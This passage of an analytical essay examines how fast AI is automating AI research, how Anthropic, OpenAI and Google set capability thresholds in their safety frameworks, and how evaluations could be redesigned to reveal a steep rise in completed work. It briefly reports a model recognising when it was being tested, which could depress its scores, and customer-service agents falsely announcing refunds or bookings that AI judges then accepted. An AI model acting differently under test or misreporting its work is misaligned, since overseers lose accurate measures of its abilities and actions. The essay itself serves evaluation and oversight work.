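Cotra reaches a much higher figure of roughly 10, mainly because she counts training compute separately. Models improve through better software and larger training runs. If the two contribute equally and AI speeds up only the software, then software must advance three times as fast to double the total rate of progress, since 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for software. She also assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so labour must rise by the square of the software speedup, or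 four to nine times. She then raises the estimate because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Anthropic's employees informally report a roughly 12-fold gain, close to Cotra's estimate. Self-reports like this are weak evidence. In METR's trial, open-source developers thought they were about 20% faster with AI when they were about 20% slower.

Tadepalli's objection matters here too. Under Greenblatt's formula, tripling the pace of software progress requires labour to be 7.4 times as effective if experiment compute grows at its usual rate. If the company increases compute in step with labour, a threefold gain in each is enough. The same observed acceleration could therefore come from a labour gain of anywhere from about 3 to about 10 times.

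If the work left to people were a strict bottleneck, a tenfold gain, at the top of that range, would mean that their part had shrunk to a tenth of the original work or less. That is hard to reconcile with what the companies report about their agents. Either researchers can work around the parts that AI does badly, or the true gain is well below tenfold.

### Where AI is still weak

Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the results. Such tasks are easy to use in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Benchmark gains may not carry over to the parts of research that nobody can check quickly, such as choosing a direction.

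METR tried to measure some of this work in its November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, after a period in which time horizons doubled about every four months. But models did worse on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

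The failed evaluations are a small example of a possible threshold. A nearly useful evaluation and a nonsensical one both count as zero, so the result doesn't show how close the models are to producing a useful one. Designing evaluations is also part of AI research, which makes this result more informative than another coding benchmark. However, METR's staff set the standard for usefulness, and other users might have accepted something they rejected.

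### Data from inside OpenAI and Google

Companies also measure how well agents do the work their researchers actually give them. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

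A second OpenAI post, from November, shows how uneven the agents are. They still fail most complex inference coding tasks, but Udinmwen reports that they succeed on 79% of jobs that involve checking training runs. Some of OpenAI's researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding-agent compute a day. A company would be unlikely to pay for that if agents became useful only once they could do everything.

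In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google contradict the well-known exponential charts. He compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time in real work with the length estimated from benchmarks. For the same models, the benchmark estimate is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. His numbers imply internal figures of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

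Twelve minutes seems inconsistent with agents that complete 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks. Under the formula given earlier for tasks of mixed difficulty, where the success rate is 1 ÷ (1 + t/h), a 46% success rate on tasks of about 2.8 hours implies an 80% horizon of 36 minutes. The gap closes if some requests fail regardless of their length, perhaps because they are unclear or impossible:

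success rate = (1 − u) ÷ (1 + t/h)

With u at 15%, the agents still complete 46% of the long tasks, but their 80% horizon falls to about 12 minutes because even very short requests fail 15% of the time, which leaves little room for other failures. Fitting one number after seeing the data proves little, but it shows that agents can have a very short 80% horizon and still be useful on long tasks. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his own comparison.

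Under the same formula, reliability could improve suddenly. If u fell from 15% to zero and nothing else changed, success on the long tasks would rise from 46% to 54%, and the 80% horizon would quadruple to 50 minutes. That change might let researchers stop supervising much of the shorter work, yet it would barely show in an average over long tasks. But if the failures come from impossible requests, better models can't remove them.

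### What partial automation leaves open

Evidence from 2026 shows that AI that clearly can't replace a research staff is already speeding up research, and even Tadepalli's sceptical analysis leaves it a substantial role. This does not fit Good's version of the threshold, in which AI is of little use until it is nearly good enough to take over. Christiano was right that mediocre AI researchers would come first and would matter.

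In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) accepted this conclusion but criticised the argument for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

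There may also be a second threshold close to full automation, and the current acceleration doesn't rule it out. Suppose AI does its share of the labour 100 times as fast as people, software progress follows Greenblatt's formula with experiment compute growing at its usual rate, and software and training compute contribute equally to progress. A ninefold gain in labour then makes overall progress 2.2 times as fast, close to METR's estimate for Anthropic. The table shows how much of the labour AI would have to do to produce the ninefold gain, depending on how easily other work can substitute for the work people still do.

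| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Share of the original labour that AI does | Share that people still do | Share of researchers' time that this part now takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict bottleneck) | 90% | 10% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 26% | 77% |
| 1 | 48% | 52% | 52% |

In every row, full automation would raise the labour gain to 100 and overall progress to about 6.8 times its old pace. The same acceleration today could therefore be followed by a further tripling as either the last tenth or the last half of the work is automated. Only the strict bottleneck produces anything close to a jump. At σ = 1 the pace rises at every stage, which would give people much more warning.

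The assumptions are rough, and the 100 is invented. The gain would be smaller if ideas became harder to find, or if compute for experiments were scarce and extra labour couldn't make up for it. Growth in compute would increase the gain. The last column could help show which row is closest to reality. If researchers now spend nearly all their time on a few kinds of work that used to take up a tenth of it, the bottleneck is strict, and an AI that learned to do that work could speed up research very quickly. If they divide their time much as they did before AI, the rise is more likely to be gradual. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November post, includes a section on how the company's researchers allocate their time, so at least one company already collects this kind of data.

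## How company safety frameworks use test scores

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a safety framework that names capability thresholds for AI R&D automation and the safeguards that go with them. The thresholds describe what a model could do, or has already done, for the company's own research, and none is defined as a benchmark score. People inside the company decide whether a model has reached one. Test scores are part of their evidence, so the danger of a hidden threshold depends on how much they rely on scores that conceal it.

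### The thresholds now in force

Since July 8, 2026, Anthropic's threshold has been AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now the company assesses only AI research, because current systems are probably strongest there, other fields are harder to assess, and faster AI progress could bring on the other dangers very quickly.

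OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising it after a model came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. However, OpenAI rated its November models on the same two levels. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, also has two levels for AI research.

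| Threshold | What it takes to reach it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, regular alignment tests, and risk reports with outside review |
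| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically | Security level 3 and a safety case |
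| Google, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Security level 4 and a safety case |

Google's security levels follow a scale from RAND, a research institute, for protecting a model's weights. A thief would need the weights to run a copy of the model. Google requires a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases such a model or puts it to high-risk use internally. It does not require one before developing the model further.

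Reaching Anthropic's threshold doesn't automatically stop work either. Anthropic thinks any company at this level should make a strong argument that neither state-backed thieves nor its own chief executive could use the models to make a catastrophe much more likely. But it says it can't promise to meet that standard alone. It commits to delaying development only in certain cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

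Of the three companies, only OpenAI requires an outright halt when a model reaches a certain threshold. The same rule applies to cybersecurity, where OpenAI's record shows how temporary a halt can be. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and released them with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

### From a test result to a verdict

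OpenAI describes in the most detail how test scores lead to a decision. It runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance that may mean the model has reached a worrying level of capability. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. If the scores stay below the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model hasn't reached that level. Otherwise, it can decide that the model has reached it or ask for a deeper study, which might involve outside experts. OpenAI calls the decision a "holistic judgment", so the scores alone don't settle it, and the company's leadership can overrule the group's advice.

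Models reach a cut-off sooner when a test gives partial credit. On the physics benchmark described earlier, three of the seven models would reach a 50% cut-off if it applied to their average scores, and none would if it applied to complete closure. Partial credit is therefore the more cautious choice for setting off a cut-off, but it becomes misleading when someone sees a model ten points below the cut-off and assumes there is plenty of time left.

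In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, making it the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to the public. GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, did not reach that level. For biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate sets of evaluations for the High and Critical levels. For self-improvement, it lists evaluations for High and some "additional informational assessments", but no set for Critical. There may be a good reason for this, since half of the Critical definition concerns the pace of a whole company's research, which no test of a single model can measure. Still, a hidden threshold would do the most damage in the range between a good assistant and a fully automated researcher, where Astra now falls.

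The scores may also understate the model's ability if it behaves differently when tested. Mowshowitz relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Where OpenAI can't rule out that a score is too low for this reason, its framework calls for a cautious upper estimate instead of the measured score.

Google runs "early warning evaluations" and sets their alert thresholds low enough to trigger before a model could reach the actual capability threshold unnoticed between two full assessments. The alerts may draw on expert opinion as well as scores. How far below the capability threshold an alert must be set depends on how fast the ability improves, and a hidden threshold conceals that rate. Google says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress outpaces this margin.

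If a model triggers the alert but Google judges it still far from the real threshold, Google's response may include updating the alert. That is sensible if the test was too easy, but outsiders can't easily tell whether Google changed the alert because it was badly placed or because it was inconvenient. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April version, criticises Google for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

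All three companies face the problem that tests become less informative as models improve. On Anthropic's task of speeding up a training program, for example, a cut-off at the skilled human's fourfold gain would have been informative in May 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview was far past it within a year. Failing such a task is good evidence that a model can't replace a research staff, but passing it shows very little. Once every new model passes, the test no longer provides reassurance, and it doesn't show how close models are to being dangerous.

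When that happens, a company can write harder tests or turn to evidence from real use. Anthropic has increasingly done the latter. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic put the speed-up in AI progress at 1.5 times or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model.

### Why Anthropic dropped preset tests

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was much more mechanical. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. The company specified its evaluations in advance, ran them every three months and kept a sixfold buffer between its models and the danger level.

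In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the preset tests with a requirement to argue, from the best available evidence, that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that preset tests might miss new risks or be triggered long before a model was actually dangerous, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also found that testing every three months left teams too little time to improve the tests. It wrote that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

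A fixed margin protects a company only if it knows roughly how much ability a given amount of extra compute or research will bring. A sixfold margin may be far too cautious if completion rises slowly. If completion rises steeply, the whole rise might happen within the margin, which is the worry behind hidden thresholds. Anthropic dropped the number and asked for an argument instead. That avoids false precision, but a weak argument is harder for outsiders to spot than a missed number.

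Anthropic also dropped its duty to pause in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a "binary trigger" and cites an executive who said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic adds that if careful companies stopped and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace. It concedes that companies may differ widely on what makes a good safety argument, and says the best solution is probably for third parties to judge every leading developer's arguments.

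### What counts as doubled progress

The acceleration half of Anthropic's threshold has several conditions. The company must observe or expect AI capabilities to advance at least twice as fast as

- the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and
- the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress will probably speed up further if the trend continues.

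Doubling the rate means fitting two years' progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a company used to gain threefold from more compute and threefold from better algorithms each year, or ninefold overall. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which would normally raise the pace by much less.

Some invented numbers show why there are two comparisons. Suppose capabilities used to rise by 10 points a year at their fastest.

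| Expected rate now without AI's help | Actual rate | Does it count as doubled? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | Yes |
| 15, because of faster growth in compute | 22 | No, only 1.5 times the expected rate |
| 4, because ideas have become harder to find | 10 | No, no faster than before |

Anthropic clarified the last case in July. It reasons that if AI's help only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, the two may continue to cancel out, so progress won't necessarily keep accelerating. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace, but admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

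The reasoning holds for a runaway in capabilities, but it doesn't cover the other concern that Toner and colleagues raised, that people might understand and control much less of the research than they used to. That could happen in the last row, where AI is responsible for more than half of the progress, without this half of the threshold being met. The half about replacing the research staff would be met only once AI could replace them all.

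### Has Anthropic already crossed it?

In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra argues that it already has. She thinks METR's findings on the pace of progress and its causes match the policy's two main conditions. She works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic and hadn't seen the unredacted report.

The condition about pace is harder to settle. METR's central figure of 1.9 is just under 2, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic's baseline also differs from METR's, which compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress over some three generations in that period was faster than the average, the ratio under Anthropic's baseline would be lower than 1.9. But AI was already helping a little in 2025, so a baseline without AI's help would be slower and the ratio higher.

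The condition about causes is easier to meet, because it requires only that a substantial contribution from automation be plausible. METR's guess of about 80% easily meets it. Tadepalli's estimate of less than half might meet it too, though he attributes much of the rest to compute, which the policy names as a separate cause. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent the acceleration from continuing, but Anthropic redacted that analysis.

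On the public evidence, Cotra's reading is reasonable but uncertain. The wording supports it, because Anthropic doesn't have to observe a doubling if it expects one, and a company that thinks it may be about to meet the threshold is close to expecting it. But "may" in a stock-market filing could also reflect legal caution. The two positions probably differ by a few months at most, much less time than major security projects are likely to need.

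The date matters more for oversight. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the final call on its risk assessments. Once the company concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, it must get an outside review of any risk report it publishes with significant redactions. Before then, it must get one only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for it. So no outside review is guaranteed until Anthropic has already decided that the model crossed the threshold, which is the judgement that most needs checking. Anthropic sometimes invites scrutiny earlier, as it did with METR's investigation, but no rule required it to.

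### Early and indirect, or direct and late

A company can run a test before it uses a model, and a cut-off score set in advance is harder to explain away later. But the tests cover only part of research work, and nobody knows how their scores relate to the speed of a company's research. The observed acceleration of that research reflects all of it, including parts that no rubric covers, such as choosing what to investigate.

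Google gives a good reason for trusting its own experience here. It doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so if its researchers, who have every incentive to succeed, can't use a model to speed up their work much, probably few others can. With biological weapons, an attacker might work harder than Google to get dangerous help out of a model, so Google's tests could underestimate the risk. The argument about AI research is weaker when Google's staff have only just started using a model, since they need time to learn what it can do.

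The main weakness of waiting for acceleration is delay. Nobody can observe a model speeding up research until researchers have been using it, and by then any risk from using it inside the company has already begun. METR had about a year of data and still couldn't tell whether the pace was 1.5 or 2.8 times the old one. In a year at double speed, a company makes as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace.

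OpenAI's Critical level could be reached even later, because it requires a fivefold speed-up that lasts several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would by then have made progress that would have taken 15 months at the 2024 rate. OpenAI calls the speed-up a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research-scientist agent.

The earlier rough model, in which AI works 100 times as fast as people, gives an idea of how much work might be automated by the time overall progress reaches each speed.

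| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Labour automated when progress is twice as fast | Labour automated when progress is five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict bottleneck) | 87% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 96% |
| 1 | 43% | 87% |

In this model, full automation makes progress only 6.8 times as fast, so little is left to automate by the time progress is five times as fast. A doubling comes early enough to be useful, even with a strict bottleneck, because most of the speed-up is still to come. It may not leave much time, though, because automating the remaining 13% of the work would then more than triple the pace. The case for a lower trigger doesn't rely on the exact shares, which depend on invented numbers.

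The leading indicator is of little use without a way to tell when a model has met it. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for a superhuman research scientist, and that models are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. The essay adds that in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, self-improvement was the only tracked danger that no outside organisation had tested, while biology had two outside evaluators and cybersecurity had three. It calls for independent bodies to make the decision, because the companies profit from continuing. OpenAI's framework does provide for outside testing, but only when OpenAI judges that a model warrants it.

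Using observed acceleration instead of test scores doesn't remove the scoring problem, because METR's main public measure, AECI, is built from benchmark scores. Judging whether progress has doubled requires the points on the scale to be equally large, which they seldom are, as well as the scores to put models on the right side of a line, which is all that a cut-off requires.

A company can use both kinds of evidence. OpenAI says its High level is meant to prompt progress on security and safety research before models reach the Critical level. Anthropic writes that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger lighter versions of its safeguards. Lighter safeguards would make a false alarm less disruptive, so a company could more easily justify acting on weaker evidence, including a rise in partial scores.

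## Designing evaluations that reveal an approaching threshold

Steady partial scores can hide a steep rise in finished work. Evaluators could avoid this by dropping partial credit and publishing only completion rates. The main drawback is that strict scoring works only for models of middling ability. Models too weak to finish all score zero, however fast they are improving, and strong models can't be told apart once they all pass.

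Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published runs from eight agent benchmarks. One of them, ALE-Bench, consists of 40 programming contests. Its official score separates the ten best models into three statistically distinct groups. When the researchers recorded only whether a model beat the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten became statistically indistinguishable. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's level separated the newest models a little, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 then scored zero on every contest.

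Five of the benchmarks had published a measurement for each run, such as a speed-up. On these, between 4% and 71% of runs beat the reference result, which counts as the maximum score under pass-or-fail scoring.

| Benchmark | Reference | Runs that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | Human test-takers | 4% |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | Gold medal | 11% |
| SWE-fficiency (speeding up software) | An expert's speed-up | 36% |
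| ALE-Bench | Median human contestant | 48% |
| AlgoTune (speeding up numerical programs) | A standard solver | 71% |

In one task that the researchers reran, three models passed every time. Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, and the other two made it 1.3 times as fast, about the same as the reference solution. The test measured these speeds and then discarded them.

Whether graded scores help also depends on how the evaluator averages them. SWE-fficiency's official score is a harmonic mean, the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/score, so the worst tasks dominate it. An agent with speed-ups of 10, 10 and 0.1 scores 0.29, and one with 2, 2 and 0.1 scores 0.27, although the first is five times as fast on two of the three tasks. The official score could not separate any of the seven models on SWE-fficiency, but counting how often each model matched the expert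 separated them into four groups.

Dong, Zhan and Hu recommend checking strictly whether a result is acceptable, scoring its quality on a separate scale that lets it exceed the reference, and reporting cost separately. They want to rank models, but a good ranking doesn't show how close the best model is to a threshold. Measuring that distance takes several further changes, most of which take more work than a new formula.

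### Publish how partial scores and completion fit together

An evaluator should report the average partial score, the completion rate, and how many attempts missed none, one, two or more of the indispensable requirements. If attempts that used to miss four requirements now miss one, these counts show the change before the completion rate moves. Reporting them takes almost no extra work, since the grader has already marked each requirement.

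*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) shows how much a pass-or-fail result can leave out. It compares pairs of agent runs, one with written instructions for the kind of task at hand and one without. In the 879 pairs where both runs failed, the instructions raised the checklist score by more than 10 points in 21% of pairs and lowered it by more than 10 points in 19%.

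Counting missing requirements works only if the list is complete. In one of the failed runs, the agent had met all nine items on the checklist according to the log, but the benchmark's own test rejected the file it had saved. Qin and colleagues therefore add the official result as a tenth item, which lowers the run's score from 100 to 90. An evaluator could go further and count an attempt as complete only if the finished product passes an independent test.

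### Decide in advance what a usable result needs

Evaluators should label the essential requirements before they test any model, as some rubrics already do with critical criteria. Otherwise a company that sees an awkward result can call a missed requirement vital or minor, whichever suits it.

The pass mark should come from people who would use the result. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research tasks in materials science and biology, requires the expert who contributes each task to set the mark before any run, at the level below which a practitioner would reject the work. The graded score remains the main result, and the pass mark is used to report a pass or fail beside it.

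One task asks an agent to identify a crystal from an X-ray pattern and measure its repeating unit. Its score is

score = G × (0.25 × fit to the pattern + 0.25 × fit relative to noise + 0.5 × accuracy of the measurements)

where G is 1 if the agent names the right crystal structure and supplies the required files, and 0 otherwise. An agent with sub-scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 gets 0.85 for the right structure and nothing for the wrong one. An X-ray pattern can fit the wrong structure well, so without G the agent might earn half the marks for a wrong answer. *SkillBuffBench* has only four tasks so far and no results, so it offers a design to copy rather than evidence that the design works.

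Practitioners' standards also differ, as METR's study of maintainers showed, so a single expert's pass mark could put the threshold in the wrong place. Evaluators can ask several practitioners to judge the agents' attempts, mixed with finished human work, and publish the completion rate under each person's standard. If the rates are similar, it hardly matters which expert sets the standard. This takes expert time. For AI research, the best-informed practitioners often work for the company under test, so some of the judges should come from outside it.

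In open-ended research, evaluators will discover some essential requirements only after they have graded some models. An evaluator who saves every attempt can add these requirements and regrade the older models. If the evaluator applies the longer list only to new models, a real rise in ability could look like a pause.

### Find out what near misses lack

Work that needs ten more minutes and work that someone must start again can get the same partial score, so evaluators should record how long near misses take to repair. In METR's 2025 study, reviewers estimated repair times with a finished solution available. All 15 patches had at least three of the five kinds of fault METR looked for, including those that had passed the project's tests. Evaluators could measure repair time better by giving near misses to people who haven't seen the scores or a solution, and timing them until the result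 is acceptable.

Twenty repairs of an hour or two each would take most of a working week. Repair times also depend on who does the repairs, so the same people should repair a mixture of old and new models' work. A fresh agent should attempt the repairs as well, because a fault that another agent can fix does not prevent automation. If repair time falls sharply while the completion rate stays near zero, models may soon produce finished work.

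Evaluators can also supply the step an agent missed and check whether it completes the rest of the task. Suppose two agents attempt a task with ten independent parts, all of which are needed for success.

| | Agent with one weak part | Agent with no weak part |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting each part right | 95% on nine parts, 5% on the tenth | 86% on every part |
| Average partial score | 86 | 86 |
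| Completion rate | 3% | 22% |
| Completion rate with the weakest part supplied | 63% | 26% |

One specific improvement would raise the completion rate of the agent with one weak part from 3% to about 63%, while the other agent has to improve everywhere. The usual figures don't show this difference, because the average scores are equal and the completion rates make the agent with one weak part look less worrying.

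The experiment needs a correct version of the missing step and some new runs. Unlike the milestone method, it leaves the agent to do everything else in its own way. It can still mislead if the supplied step contains hints about later ones, or if it forces the agent to abandon an approach that would have worked. It also shows little when the agent is weak at two parts, because the agent can still fail on one when given the other. Evaluators could supply two parts at once, but a ten-part task has 45 pairs, so they would have to use the pattern of failures to choose likely ones.

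### Vary the compute and the number of attempts

A completion rate measured with one compute budget applies only to that budget. Evaluators should run at least some attempts with several times the usual compute and plot completion against it. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget they can afford, they should report the result as a lower bound, because users may soon be able to afford more compute and complete more tasks with the same model.

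Repeated attempts show whether an agent is unreliable or lacks an ability. *SkillBuffBench* will report the share of tasks that an agent passes at least once in three attempts and the share it passes every time. Two agents that both succeed in 40% of attempts can differ widely on these measures. An agent with a 40% chance on every task will pass about 78% of tasks at least once and 6% every time, while one that always passes 40% of the tasks and always fails the rest will score 40% on both. The first agent is much closer to completing most of the tasks, since it might be enough for it to check its work better or for users to have a reliable way to pick out the successes.

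Ten of these runs, each with ten times the usual compute, cost as much as 100 ordinary ones. Extra compute also can't fully substitute for a better model, because some abilities stay missing at any affordable budget. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that the next model will fail too.

### Test often enough to see the rise

How often to test depends on how long the steep region lasts. Under the half-life model, the completion rate rises from 10% to 90% over about 4.5 doublings of the time horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, the rise takes about 18 months, and at least four tests will fall within it if they are run every four months. If the horizon doubles every two months, the rise takes about nine months, and the same schedule guarantees only two tests during it.

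METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine company policies that state how often to evaluate models. The interval is only part of the delay, because a test can miss an ability that is already there. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) proposes estimating how long an evaluation takes, on average, to detect that a model has crossed a threshold. In a simple version, the crossing happens at a random time between tests, and each later test has an independent chance d of detecting it:

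average delay = interval × (1/2 + (1 − d)/d)

With a test every three months, the average delay in detecting that a threshold has been crossed is six weeks if the tests never miss it and four and a half months if they miss it half the time. Halving the interval halves the delay, but better elicitation can shorten the delay more by making misses less frequent.

Frequent tests of finished models don't help if one new generation crosses the whole steep region. Companies would then have to test partly trained versions as well, and retest existing models after any large change to the harness or the training method. Running the tests takes time from the staff who should be improving them, which is one reason Anthropic gave up its three-month schedule. Companies could reduce the burden by running a quick set of tests on every version and a full evaluation when any of those scores changes, but the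 quick set might miss the ability that matters.

### Act a stated distance before the threshold

A safety margin should cover the time it takes to prepare safeguards plus the longest gap between tests. Suppose a company wants stronger security in place before its agents complete half of a set of tasks. The security work takes six months and the tests run every four months, so the company must act ten months ahead. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the margin is 2.5 doublings.

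The steeper the curve, the lower the trigger must be. If tasks vary in difficulty as in the mixed formula given earlier, the completion rate is 15% at 2.5 doublings before the halfway point. If every task follows the same half-life, the rate at that point is only 2%. An evaluator can rule out a 15% rate with 19 failures in a row, but needs 149 to rule out 2%.

For a steep curve, no practical number of ordinary attempts would give ten months' warning. The company would have to include other evidence in its trigger, such as shorter repair times or a high completion rate when the company supplies the missing step. It should write down these conditions before testing and compare them with the upper end of the statistical range, not the central estimate.

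Some companies already act early. Google DeepMind (2025) writes that it applies safety and security measures before models reach its critical thresholds. Earlier triggers bring more false alarms, and a company that has responded to several may start to ignore the trigger or raise it, which is another reason to begin with lighter safeguards. The margin between the trigger and the threshold also gives less time if research speeds up.

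### Check the graders on every new model

All these measurements depend on grading, and AI judges often accept failed work. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, asked three models to judge patches that 35 coding agents wrote for 250 programming requests, then compared their verdicts with the test results. For the median agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66% of the failed patches, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. The judges saw only the request and the patch and couldn't run code, so judges with better tools might be more accurate.

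This kind of error can itself hide a threshold. Taking GPT-6 Sol's median error rates, which include rejecting 22% of the successful patches, the judged pass rate is

judged rate = 0.78 × true rate + 0.40 × (1 − true rate)

If the true completion rate rises tenfold, from 5% to 50%, the judged rate rises only from 42% to 59%.

The judges' error rate also varies between agents. On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed patches from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the less capable half. A new model could therefore get a much better judged score just because its failed patches look more convincing. Correcting the scores with error rates from the previous version raised the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

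Partial completion is one thing that misleads judges. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, a study of agents that operate phones, found judges that overlooked requirements the agent hadn't met and passed the attempt, a mistake that scores a near miss as a success.

Agents' own claims also mislead AI judges. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that announced refunds or bookings missing from the database. Such false claims accounted for nearly half of the failures on airline and retail tasks. Five AI judges were tested on telling these failures from real successes. Even with the full task specification, none scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple program trained to spot telltale wording reached 0.83, though an agent could probably learn to avoid that wording.

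A detailed rubric helps, within limits. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* tested AI marking of exam answers and found that cheap judges agreed with expensive ones when given a rubric, but scores were inflated without it. Nearly all the benefit came from the official answer, which open-ended research usually lacks. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, improved a rubric by showing a small model examples of its grading mistakes. On customer-service tasks, this cut the number of failed attempts wrongly passed from nine to six out of 52. On a shopping benchmark, 22 out of 47 failed attempts still passed.

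Judges should also ignore an agent's claims and count only evidence such as files and test results. Qin and colleagues told their judge to do this, and to abstain when the log was inconclusive. They then took some items the judge had passed and replaced the decisive evidence with plausible but wrong values. The judge still passed 22% of those items.

Li recommends using tests or human experts to check a sample of each new version's work alongside the old version's work on the same tasks. This is expensive because the AI judge helps little, and with 80 checked tasks, adding its verdicts narrowed the range of uncertainty by only 5%. Tests can also be wrong. Dong, Zhan and Hu report that, for the median leading agent, stricter tests rejected 18% of the patches that had passed a popular coding benchmark.

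Quinn and colleagues argue that passing failed work is a worse error than failing successful work, which just means trying again. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, however, failing successful work can hide a real ability, so evaluators need to measure both error rates.

### A worked redesign

Take an invented research task with ten parts worth 10 points each. The agent must find a better way to choose training data for a small AI model and show that it works, a job that would take a researcher 20 hours. Practitioners have labelled six parts indispensable:

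- a correct baseline;
- working code for the new method;
- no test data in the training set;
- equal compute for both methods;
- enough repeated runs to tell a gain from noise;
- a conclusion that matches the results.

The other four parts are readable code, clear charts, a record of failed ideas and a comparison with earlier work.

A company tests a new model every four months. Its first three models, A, B and C, average 62, 70 and 78 points. It plans to begin six months of security work when a model reaches 90. At eight points per model, the fifth model will reach 90 eight months after C, so the company carries on as before.

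The fuller report covers 40 ordinary attempts per model, graded by experts, and some extra runs.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average partial score | 62 | 70 | 78 |
| Attempts missing no indispensable part | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Attempts missing one | 4 | 17 | 26 |
| Attempts missing two | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Attempts missing three or more | 26 | 10 | 4 |
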